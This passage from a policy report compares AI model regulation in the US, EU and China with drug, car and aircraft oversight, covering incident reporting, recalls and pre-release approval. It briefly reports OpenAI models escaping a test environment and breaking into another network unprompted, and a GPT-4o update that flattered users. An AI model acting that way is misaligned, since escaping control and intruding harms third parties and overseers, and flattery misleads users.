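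- regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally.

The developer must disclose whether it used outside evaluators, but it doesn't have to use them. Once it publishes a framework, it must follow that framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This makes a company's promises legally binding, but the company still writes them and can change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. So in February Anthropic could still have dropped its promise to pause.

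New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version legislators passed in 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. With the ban, New York would have had something like the self-certification system for American cars.

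### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for systems with particular high-risk uses.

The EU AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

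Most developers plan to comply by following a code of practice that independent experts drew up in 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it meets the law.

The safety chapter covers many of the same topics as the frameworks companies already write. A template by METR (2025), based mainly on that chapter, has sections on finding risks, analysing them, deciding whether they are acceptable and choosing safeguards. The company sets its own limits for each risk and may go ahead only if it judges the model to be within them. It must normally bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified.

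The company also sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, usually before release. It can release the model without the office's approval, as soon as it has decided for itself that the risks are acceptable. A European car maker, by contrast, can't sell a new model of car until an authority has approved it.

The Commission has strong powers after a model is released. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test a model itself, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict a model or take it off the market. Unlike the Commerce Department in June, it would act under a law written for AI models, with published duties and a right of appeal.

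#### High-risk uses

The Act's other main set of rules covers systems used for sensitive purposes, such as choosing job applicants, marking exams or deciding who gets a loan. Before selling one, the maker must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight.

For most of these uses, the maker does the assessment itself, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark, which also appears on household appliances sold in Europe. Some systems that identify people by their faces or other features need an outside assessor. AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices, goes through that process.

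These requirements were due to apply from August 2026. In May the EU's institutions agreed to postpone them until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. They argued that companies couldn't comply properly before the technical standards were ready.

### China

Since August 2023, China has required companies to clear a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before launching many AI services. The rule covers services that generate text, images or other content for the public and could influence public opinion, including any general chatbot. The company assesses the service itself or hires someone to do it, then files the results. Officials review them and can ask for changes. Under Chinese law, this is a filing rather than a licence, but in practice it works much like approval because a company can't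 properly launch until the regulator has accepted the filing.

The regulator also has a published test with pass marks, which American and European officials lack. A 2024 technical standard, which later became the basis of a national standard, requires a company to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The company draws at least 1,000 of them to test the model, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it shouldn't answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

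Most of China's test concerns the model's output. Its list of 31 risks includes undermining the state, discrimination, false information and breaches of privacy. Chinese officials can therefore hold back a chatbot that criticises the Communist Party. The test's political content is a good reason for other countries not to copy it.

The pass marks would also be far too low to prevent rare disasters. A model could give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass, which might be tolerable for factual mistakes but not for instructions on making a weapon. The rule covers services for the public in China, so it doesn't apply to a model that a company uses only for its own research.

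## Monitoring, updates and withdrawal after release

Some faults appear only after a product has reached many people, so regulators of drugs, cars and aircraft can act against products already on sale. Their term for collecting evidence of harm at this stage is post-market surveillance.

### Side effects that trials miss

Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, and its maker gives it to 3,000 people in a trial. There is a 74% chance that the trial will include no cases. Even if one person falls ill, the doctors may reasonably blame something else. If a million people then take the drug, it will cause liver failure in about 100 of them.

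Doctors and patients can report suspected side effects to the FDA, and drug companies must pass on the serious ones they learn of. These reports are most useful when the side effect is an unusual illness. A few dozen reports of liver failure in healthy young people would stand out, but the same number of extra heart attacks among the elderly probably wouldn't.

The painkiller Vioxx caused that second kind of harm. The FDA approved it in 1999, and about 20 million Americans took it. A trial of some 8,000 people, published in 2000, found several times as many heart attacks with Vioxx as with an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck, which made Vioxx, argued that naproxen protected the heart. That explanation failed in 2004, when a trial testing whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon found about twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events with the drug as with a placebo. Merck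 withdrew Vioxx that September. The FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues later estimated that it caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

Collecting complaints would probably never have settled the question. Researchers needed a comparison group, and they needed to follow it for a long time, because the difference in the second trial appeared only after about 18 months. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to order further studies of drugs already on sale.

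### Recalls of driverless-car software

NHTSA doesn't approve cars before sale, so it relies heavily on finding defects afterwards. It opens an investigation when complaints or crash reports suggest a pattern, and it can order a recall if the maker doesn't start one.

In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 robotaxis that sometimes drove past stopped school buses. One of its own updates had created the fault, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo wrote. The cars already had features to keep them from holding up buses. The update changed how they predicted what other road users would do, and a car waiting for a school bus could now conclude that it was in the way and drive on. Events then went as follows:

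- **Mid-September:** Waymo installs the update across most of its fleet.
- **22 September:** A car passes a school bus with its stop arm out, the first known case.
- **October:** Engineers investigate a rise in such cases and find the cause.
- **5 to 17 November:** Waymo installs a fix in every car.
- **2 December:** Waymo's safety board decides to hold a recall.

The fix reached the whole fleet in 12 days, and no owner had to take a car to a garage. But eight weeks passed between the first known case and the last repair. No car hit anyone because of the fault.

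A recall that starts after the repair is finished still creates a public record and lets NHTSA check whether the repair worked. Waymo's repair may not have worked. In November 2026 the agency opened an inquiry because most of the school-bus violations had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo had been confident enough in its fixes to refuse a request from Texas officials to suspend service in school districts.

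A company can also withdraw part of a service. Waymo restricted freeway driving in June 2026 because its cars could enter closed construction zones (NHTSA, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones*, 2026). After it returned to freeways, its cars had 11 more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Nobody was hurt. On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company then stopped using freeways everywhere else (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It kept carrying passengers on ordinary streets. When it recalled the software later that month, it was still working on a fix (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026).

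### Orders to modify or ground aircraft

The FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, which requires airlines to inspect or modify a type of aircraft by a deadline or stop flying it. It can also ground a fleet, as it did with the 737 MAX.

In November 2025, regulators ordered urgent changes to Airbus A320-family aircraft after one operated by JetBlue suddenly lost height, injuring passengers. Airbus had found that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer. On most of the about 6,000 affected aircraft, engineers reinstalled an earlier version of the software, which took a few hours. AI companies can also return a hosted model to an earlier version if they have kept that version and have good reason to think it was safer.

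### When an update becomes a new product

If every update to an AI product needed a new approval, its maker might stop updating it. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that this already happens with medical AI in Europe. An update there can trigger a new assessment, and the cost often leads makers to freeze the model they sell. A frozen model can become less accurate as patients and clinical practice change, so a strict rule on updates can make a product less safe.

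The FDA deals with this through a "predetermined change control plan", which a maker can submit when it first applies to sell a device. FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the subject, describes its parts:

- a list of the changes the maker intends to make;
- the methods it will use to develop and test each change, and the results the changed device must achieve;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

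If the FDA authorises the plan and the maker follows it, those changes need no further application. For example, the developers of Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, retrained it under such a plan. The new version had to meet the same accuracy targets as the original, on patients whose data the developers hadn't used in training, and do no worse than the old version in subgroups (*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*).

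The plans are optional, and only 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 had one, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. They don't allow new medical uses or unrestricted replacement of the model, as *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* explains. Freyer and colleagues point out that they also can't cover changes nobody foresaw when the maker applied.

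A regulator could use similar plans for routine changes to a hosted AI model. It might let a company retrain its misuse filter every week if each new filter stops every attack the previous one stopped and blocks no more than 2% of a fixed set of harmless requests. A new underlying model would need a full review.

Some changes to an AI system would need a new safety review even if they left the model's weights alone. A model that gains access to a web browser and a company's payment system can do much more harm than it could before. California requires a robotaxi company to get permission before it expands its operational design domain (the conditions in which its cars are designed to drive), even if the car stays the same. An AI regulator could likewise treat a model as a new product when it gets new tools or a much wider group of users.

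### The FDA's consultation on generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, which produces new text or images instead of choosing from a fixed set of outputs. The possible inputs are too varied to test exhaustively, so the agency is considering a process modelled on how doctors qualify, according to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). A device would first take an exam on clinical knowledge and on whether it recognises when to call for human help. It would then go through tests closer to real practice. In one of these, called shadow deployment, it would run in a working hospital without affecting anyone's care.

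After an AI medical device goes on sale, its maker might periodically repeat the examination and have clinicians review a sample of the device's answers. According to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026), the FDA asked "whether it is appropriate to accept greater premarket uncertainty" in return for more such monitoring.

The trade makes sense only if the monitoring happens. Williams and Scurrell cite a finding that just 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA have a plan for surveillance after deployment. Lenz (2026) writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA has proposed similar trades for other devices but has been reluctant to make them, and that it may need new legal powers to require the monitoring. One way to enforce it would be to let a device's authorisation expire unless the maker submits the results. Without enforcement, a company could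 sell early and then put little effort into looking for problems.

Many of these devices will also depend on a general-purpose model from another company. A hospital's assistant could pass its examination in March and behave differently in April because the supplier had updated the model. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA would hold the device's maker responsible for the finished product, and it asked how makers could detect such updates, for instance through contracts or technical controls. Comments on the discussion paper closed in October. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says that the paper isn't even draft guidance, so formal rules may be years away.

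### Withdrawing an AI model

A company can change or withdraw a hosted model much faster than a drug company can recall pills. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Some of its testers had felt that the new model's behaviour was slightly off, but the formal tests looked good and OpenAI released the update. Users found that the model had begun to flatter them and endorse bad ideas, and OpenAI started restoring the previous version three days after the update. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone after the Commerce Department's order.

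Switching off a model also does some harm, as grounding an airline does. If a hospital relies on a model to sort urgent messages, a sudden shutdown could delay treatment. A company can reduce this risk by keeping an older model ready to take over.

None of this works for weights that people have already downloaded. The Ada Lovelace Institute has proposed that regulators should be able to make developers and hosting sites restrict or retire a harmful model, but that would only make new copies harder to find. Most dangerous products become less common over time, as when pills expire or old cars are scrapped. Weights don't wear out, and people may later find ways to get more capability from them, so a model can become more dangerous after its release.

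A developer that plans to publish a model's weights could first offer the model as a hosted service for a few months. It would learn about many faults while it could still fix them. But it would also have to test the model without the safeguards that users could remove once they have the weights.

### Staged release and clinical trials

AI companies sometimes give a powerful model to trusted users before everyone else. This resembles the phases of a drug trial because few people are exposed when the least is known about the product, but the comparison fails in several ways.

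When a company gives trusted users early access to a model, it picks them partly because they are unlikely to misuse it, so their good behaviour is little guide to what criminals will do with it. Drug trials are different because volunteers react to the drug much as later patients will. In cybersecurity, early access can still be valuable because it gives defenders a head start, even if the company learns nothing new about the model.

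A clinical trial has a comparison group and a measure of success chosen in advance, and the FDA can stop it. A company running a staged release of an AI system doesn't have to say beforehand what result would make it stop the release.

The last step is also much larger. Suppose a fault causes serious harm once in ten million requests, and trusted users make a million requests in total. There is about a 90% chance that none of them will encounter it. If the general public then makes a billion requests a day, it will cause harm about 100 times on the first day. A company that increased access tenfold at a time, and waited at each step, would have a better chance of finding the fault early.

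### Incident reports

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and five days later filed the report that federal rules require. According to NHTSA's public summary, the child ran out from behind a double-parked car and had minor injuries.

Nothing comparable exists for most harm involving AI models. California and a few other governments require developers to report the most serious incidents. But California exempts the individual reports from its public-records law and will publish only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027.

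Researchers therefore rely heavily on incidents that become public in other ways. Stanford University's AI Index recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Williams and Scurrell, who consider these figures severe underestimates. The increase might mean that AI is becoming more dangerous, that more people are using it or that journalists are paying more attention. Nobody can calculate the rate of incidents per use without a count of how often AI is used.

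Anyone can calculate a rate for Waymo's school-bus fault. The company's cars were driving about two million miles a week in autumn 2025, according to NHTSA. Waymo knew of 12 citations for the fault over about seven weeks, or roughly one for every 1.2 million miles. A rate per school bus encountered would allow a better comparison. AI companies could publish how many requests they receive for medical advice or computer code, which would give researchers a similar denominator for failure rates.

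AI incidents also have no common definition of harm. Federal rules specify which crashes a robotaxi company must report, such as those that put someone in hospital. Williams and Scurrell's examples of AI harm include a voice assistant that told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug, and a fraud in which an employee sent $25 million to criminals after a video call with fake colleagues. A total that combines such different events is hard to interpret.

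Even with a shared definition, many incidents would go unreported. A robotaxi's sensors record a crash, but a company whose model helped someone write malware may never hear about the victims. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants businesses that build on a model, and professionals who use it, to report incidents and near misses too. Reports of near misses are most useful for the worst harms, because regulators can't wait for several catastrophes before they identify a pattern.

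### When fast withdrawal is enough

Even if a company can switch off a model within hours, the model may need strict approval before release, depending on how soon someone notices the harm and whether anyone can undo it.

Suppose a fault in a hosted model injures 100 people a day. If the company notices after three days and needs an hour to switch the model off, about 300 people are hurt. If it notices after a year, about 36,500 are hurt, and how quickly it can switch the model off hardly matters. Vioxx was on sale for more than five years before Merck withdrew it, and a faster recall once Merck had decided to act would have prevented very little of the harm.

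| Problem | When someone would probably notice | What remains after withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| A coding assistant makes an obvious mistake | Within hours | Usually nothing, if the programmer kept a copy |
| An update makes a chatbot flatter its users | Within days | Some bad decisions that people can't reverse |
| A chatbot slowly makes teenagers more isolated | After months or years | Lasting harm to some of them |
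| A model helps someone design a weapon | Possibly only after an attack | The person still has the design |
| Someone retrains published weights to remove the safeguards | Possibly never | The altered model, and any copies |

Fast withdrawal is a good reason for lighter checks on the first problem and, to some extent, the second, but it does little about the others. A regulator could therefore ask for more evidence before release when a model could do serious, permanent harm before anyone had time to react, and for the most evidence when the developer plans to publish the weights.

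Someone also has to be willing to use the switch. Waymo kept driving near schools because it trusted its fix, and the FAA let the 737 MAX fly for more than four months after the first crash. A company may be just as reluctant to shut down a model that millions of customers pay for. The company could make the decision easier by publishing, before release, a list of events that would lead it to withdraw the model, and a regulator could hold it to that list.

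## The arguments over mandatory approval of AI models

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, one of President Trump's economic advisers, compared checks on new AI models with the approval of new drugs. Trump's executive order in June ruled out mandatory licensing, but the idea survived in Congress. On 3 December Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

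The case for mandatory approval depends on five premises:

1. An AI model could do severe harm that is hard to reverse.
2. Its developer wouldn't bear the full cost of that harm.
3. Tests can tell safer models from more dangerous ones.
4. A regulator can apply the tests before the model is out of date.
5. Delay costs less than the harm it prevents.

Someone could accept the first two claims and still prefer lawsuits, audits or a power to withdraw models after release. The case for mandatory approval also depends on the other three, which are harder to defend.

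### Severe and lasting harm

Few people deny that an AI disaster is possible, but many doubt that it is likely enough to justify a special law. Most harm from AI so far has been of familiar kinds, such as fraud and bad advice, for which courts already have remedies. Using a model to break into a bank, for example, is already a crime. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in many AI companies, argues that governments should punish harmful uses of AI and not regulate its development.

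Punishment works best when the police can find a culprit and a court can repair the damage. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into another organisation's network without being told to, so there was no criminal user to punish. An engineered pandemic might have a culprit, but imprisoning that person would not reverse the deaths.

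The July break-in is good evidence that a developer can lose control of a model, but much weaker evidence that losing control would kill people. An open letter to the Senate, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), goes further, describing the risks from the most advanced systems as "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential". Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and many other groups signed it.

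One can accept the first premise for a few abilities, such as helping to design a pathogen or attacking computer networks unaided, without settling that dispute. The premise then supports requiring approval for the small number of models that might have those abilities, but not for everything a chatbot does.

### Who pays for a disaster

In 1984 the legal economist Steven Shavell set out when the threat of lawsuits makes a company careful enough and when the law needs safety rules as well. Lawsuits work badly if the company couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause, or if its victims probably wouldn't sue. They work better if the company understands its risks much better than a regulator could.

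AI developers could easily cause more harm than they could pay for. Suppose a model helps someone start a pandemic that kills ten million people. At $10 million per death, roughly the figure American agencies use when they weigh safety rules, the harm would be $100 trillion. A developer worth $2 trillion could pay for at most 2% of that harm. Victims of a cyberattack may also never learn which model the attacker used.

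Shavell's point about knowledge favours lawsuits, because developers know far more about their models than officials do. Companies also have reasons besides lawsuits to be careful. OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed models in 2026, and either would lose customers, staff and investors after a disaster.

Competition weakens these incentives. Anthropic gave it as the reason for dropping its promise to pause. A company that spends three months making a model safer bears the full cost of the delay, while most of the people it protects are not its customers. Nuclear operators have a similar problem, and American law requires them to carry insurance as well as get a licence.

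Congress could also strengthen the incentives through liability. The draft SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. OpenAI also supports liability for severe harms in a blueprint for federal law that it published in June, but Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the blueprint states this as a single principle and leaves the details open. Tougher liability would help with harms that a company could pay for, but much less with a harm as large as a pandemic, because a bankrupt company can't pay more however strict the law is.

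### Whether the tests are good enough

A regulator can't usefully approve models if it can't tell which ones are dangerous. Current tests don't reliably predict how a model will behave unsupervised, and Khan notes that experts haven't agreed on how to measure loss of control or AI that improves itself. An AI regulator would have no test as good as the trials with comparison groups that the FDA can ask for.

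Imperfect tests can still be worth using. Suppose that 10 of the next 200 models are dangerous, and that a regulator's tests catch 60% of dangerous models but also raise a false alarm about 10% of safe ones. (The figures are invented.)

| | Dangerous models | Safe models | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail the tests | 6 | 19 | 24% |
| Pass the tests | 4 | 171 | About 2% |

Without the tests, 5% of the released models would be dangerous, so screening cuts the rate by more than half. But since three-quarters of the models that fail are safe, a failure should lead to closer examination or stronger safeguards before a ban. Four dangerous models also pass, and customers may trust them more because the government has approved them.

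The tests might improve if releases depended on them. In its 2024 study of what AI policy could learn from the FDA, the AI Now Institute argued that one of the agency's most valuable effects is making companies produce information. American drug trials became much more rigorous after Congress required well-controlled studies in 1962. The Ada Lovelace Institute also wants developers to carry the burden of proof.

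That reply is persuasive about evidence that researchers already know how to collect, such as how well a filter resists attack, but less so about alignment. When the 1962 law made drug companies run controlled trials, doctors already knew how to run them. Nobody has invented a comparable test for alignment, so no law can make companies run one. Until such a test exists, a regulator would have to approve or refuse some models largely on judgement.

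### Whether a regulator could keep up

If a review takes ten months, as the FDA's does, a frontier model may have a successor before its review is over. CAISI, which would probably do the reviews in the United States, has a budget of only $15 million.

However, there are few developers to regulate. Khan counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that the government could assess them directly, perhaps faster and more independently than private firms could. If each lab released four major models a year and each review occupied one team for a month, two teams could do all 20 reviews in ten months. In practice the government would need more teams, because companies often launch models within days of each other. It would also have to compete with those companies for experts, and hiring them may be harder than funding the extra teams.

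Reviewers can start before a model is finished. The SAFE draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could follow a model through development and test it before company staff use it. This would also help the evaluators catch late changes like the one the FAA missed in Boeing's 737 MAX.

Rules, like models, can go out of date. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that promotes private auditing of AI, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work". He would rather have private auditors compete to develop better methods. A law could avoid much of the problem by stating what a model must not do and letting the regulator update the tests, although each change to a binding requirement would normally need public consultation.

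The greater risk in the short run is that Congress gives a regulator duties without the means to carry them out. The FRONTIER Act, which a bipartisan group in the House introduced in July, would put a new under secretary of commerce in charge. The official first appears in the bill's list of definitions. He or she would have 180 days to write rules on company safety frameworks, on licensing auditors and on which changes to a model count as substantial. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists many other duties, including reviewing incident reports and advising on emergency orders. A new office might well miss some of those deadlines, so the law has to specify what happens if it does.

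### What delay costs

People can die waiting for a good drug to be approved, and some opponents of mandatory approval for AI models expect AI regulation to repeat the problem. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* bases this argument on deaths that critics attribute to slow drug approval.

Estimates of those deaths vary widely. In 1985 David Gieringer compared the United States with countries that approved drugs sooner. He estimated that delay caused between 21,000 and 120,000 American deaths a decade, while the FDA's greater caution saved at most about 10,000 lives. If that were right, the delays would have killed at least twice as many people as the caution saved.

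Beta blockers, which lower the risk of death after a heart attack, are one of the main examples in this debate. When the FDA approved the beta blocker timolol for this purpose in November 1981, it said the drug could save up to 17,000 lives a year. Critics multiply figures like this by the years Americans waited. But the large Norwegian trial that showed timolol's benefit was published only that April. Most of the wait before then was for evidence, and a faster review of timolol could have saved seven months at most. The critics have a better case about other beta blockers, which the FDA held up in the 1970s over signs of cancer in animals while Europeans were using them.

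Gieringer's estimate also describes a gap between countries that has mostly closed or reversed. In recent years, about two-thirds of the new drugs the FDA approved reached American patients first.

A 1992 change in American law allows a better measurement of the harm from slow approval. Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, the agency hired more reviewers, and typical review times roughly halved over the next decade. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that getting drugs to patients sooner had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most 56,000. Delay had therefore harmed patients, and Congress reduced it by paying for more reviewers while keeping mandatory approval.

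#### Delay for an AI model

While a new AI model awaits approval, people can normally use the previous one, so they miss only the improvements. Waiting for a new drug to be approved can be much worse, because a patient with no other treatment may die in the meantime.

Suppose a new model would save 400 more lives a year than its predecessor by giving better medical advice. Delaying its release for a three-month review would lead to about 100 more deaths. If the review removes a 1-in-5,000 chance of a disaster that would kill a million people, it saves 200 lives on average and is worth the delay. If it removes only a 1-in-20,000 chance, it saves 50 on average, which is too few to justify the delay. Whether the review is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the risk, which is the number people know least about. A one-month review that reduced the risk by the same amount would lead to only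 about 33 more deaths and be worthwhile in both cases, so a quick review is much easier to defend than a slow one.

This calculation assumes that people wait, but they might switch to a foreign model that nobody has reviewed. Senator Gillibrand's office warns that the administration's "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" to access already gives companies more reason to adopt Chinese models with published weights. The best of those models are some months behind the American ones. If reviews took a month, most users would have little reason to switch, but if they took a year, the American models might no longer be ahead when they came out.

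Requiring approval could also delay the tools that defenders need. A hospital may want to use a new model to find flaws in its software before attackers do. A regulator could let such users have the model during the review, as drug regulators sometimes let very ill patients take a drug before it is approved.

### If the regulator misses its deadline

Any approval law needs a default for when the regulator hasn't decided in time, which either lets the developer release the model or makes it wait.

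Suppose developers submit 20 models a year and the regulator can review 12. If the default is to release models, eight go out each year without a review. If the default is to refuse them, eight are waiting after the first year and 16 after the second, and a developer that joined the queue then would wait 16 months. With the same staff and budget, the default determines whether the public faces the risk of unreviewed models or developers and their customers face delays.

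The default also changes developers' incentives. If a model can be released whenever the regulator fails to respond in time, a developer gains from sending a confusing application or submitting at a busy time. A developer that has to wait for approval has reason to answer questions quickly and to lobby for a well-funded regulator. Officials, however, are tempted to delay, because they can expect blame if they approve a model that causes a disaster, but few people will notice if they hold back a good one for an extra six months.

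OpenAI's blueprint would make testing by CAISI compulsory before release, but CAISI couldn't block a model, and the developer could launch it if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan concludes that the requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the capacity to keep up. The American drug law of 1938 similarly allowed a drug to be sold if the FDA missed its deadline, but the FDA could reject a drug.

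A law between these two defaults could start the review period only once an application is complete, allow one extension if the regulator publishes its reasons, and let a developer that is still waiting ask a court to order a decision. The court would set a date for the decision without deciding whether the model was safe. For the most dangerous abilities, this seems better than either default, because a staff shortage couldn't lead to the release of an unreviewed model, and no application could be delayed indefinitely.

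### The designs on offer

None of the American proposals had become law by early December 2026. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Bills that haven't passed when the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

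The table compares three proposals from Congress and two from companies.

| Proposal | Who tests | Who decides | By what standard | If the government is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | A licensed private auditor, for the very largest developers | The developer, unless the commerce secretary issues an emergency order | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk; an order requires an "imminent" risk | Release goes ahead |
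| MONITOR Act | Private auditors | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Evaluations that the regulator establishes | No release, because approval is required |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | The commerce secretary can block a release | Safety standards that the government sets | The secretary has to act to block a model, but the standards still apply |
| OpenAI's blueprint (June) | CAISI | The developer | The developer must explain why any remaining "severe risk", an undefined term, is under control | Release goes ahead |
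| Anthropic's draft bill (October) | Evaluators who need no licence | A court, if the government asks it to block the model | An imminent catastrophic risk | Release goes ahead |

Only the MONITOR Act would clearly create a system of pre-market approval like the one for drugs. The SAFE draft comes close, and its coverage is broader because it includes models that only the developer's own staff use. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE draft the strongest of the three bills. It would let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow and to keep people meaningfully involved in research, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

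Representative Jacobs's office quotes the bill's Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy wants companies "to show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use, and wants states to keep the power to set their own safeguards.

#### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would require outside audits instead of approval. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private auditor licensed by the government. The IVO would assess whether the company's safety measures were good enough and could see unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary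 within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) treats mitigation as good enough if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. The FDA uses a similar test for drugs, but the test suits AI less well because the people who benefit from a model may not be the ones it endangers. The test also favours popular models. If two models are equally likely to help someone start a pandemic, but one has ten times as many users, that one could pass while the other fails.

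The trigger for an emergency order is unclear too. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A government lawyer could argue that a model with a small chance of causing a disaster next year poses a present risk. The developer's lawyer would reply that "imminent" must mean the disaster itself is close. If the developer won, the secretary might have to allow continued sales of a model whose risks outweighed its benefits.

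Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who co-led the July bill, released a summary of a revised version in November. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised version still relies on private auditors and sets no binding federal safety standards. Her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte of California, had not formally signed on to it by 4 December.

#### State laws

Federal bills moved away from overriding state AI laws during 2026. The July bill would have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for frontier models. A Senate draft in September would also have overridden state laws, while letting the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By December, none of the three main bills would override stronger state laws.

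A good reason for that change is that Congress can cancel a state law in a day, while a federal regulator needs years to hire staff and develop tests. Khan warns that if the override came first, companies could for a while face neither the state rules nor working federal ones.

### What the companies want

AI companies no longer agree on whether the government should be able to stop a release, if they ever did.

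**OpenAI** has changed its position more than once. In May 2023 Sam Altman told the Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the company openly advocated this policy. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration for a voluntary partnership and protection from state laws. Its June 2026 blueprint partly returned to the earlier position, proposing compulsory testing but no veto. OpenAI also proposed yearly outside audits of whether a company follows its own framework.

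**Anthropic** went further in June, eight days after OpenAI's blueprint. According to Khan, it proposed testing modelled on the FAA's, in which the government could block a model that failed or reverse its release. By October, Anthropic was circulating a narrower draft bill in Congress. Under that draft, according to The Next Web, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

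A court hearing protects developers from arbitrary decisions, and two of Anthropic's models had recently been shut down without one. But the October draft reverses the burden of proof. Under the June proposal, a model could be stopped for failing its tests, whereas the October draft would require officials to prove the danger using evidence that mostly belongs to the company.

Google argued in 2023 that existing regulators should handle AI in their own industries, with technical help from a central agency, and that the United States didn't need a new AI department. In 2025 it asked for federal rules to replace differing state ones.

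Meta has long defended publishing model weights. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models, because it thought making developers responsible for what others did with their models would discourage open releases.

Nvidia sells the chips that most of these models run on, so it gains when more companies train more models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in December 2025 that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt and he preferred federal rules.

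The main change for Google, Meta and Nvidia in 2026 was the September accord, in which all three promised to undergo outside audits. The promise doesn't commit them to supporting a law that requires audits, let alone one that requires approval.

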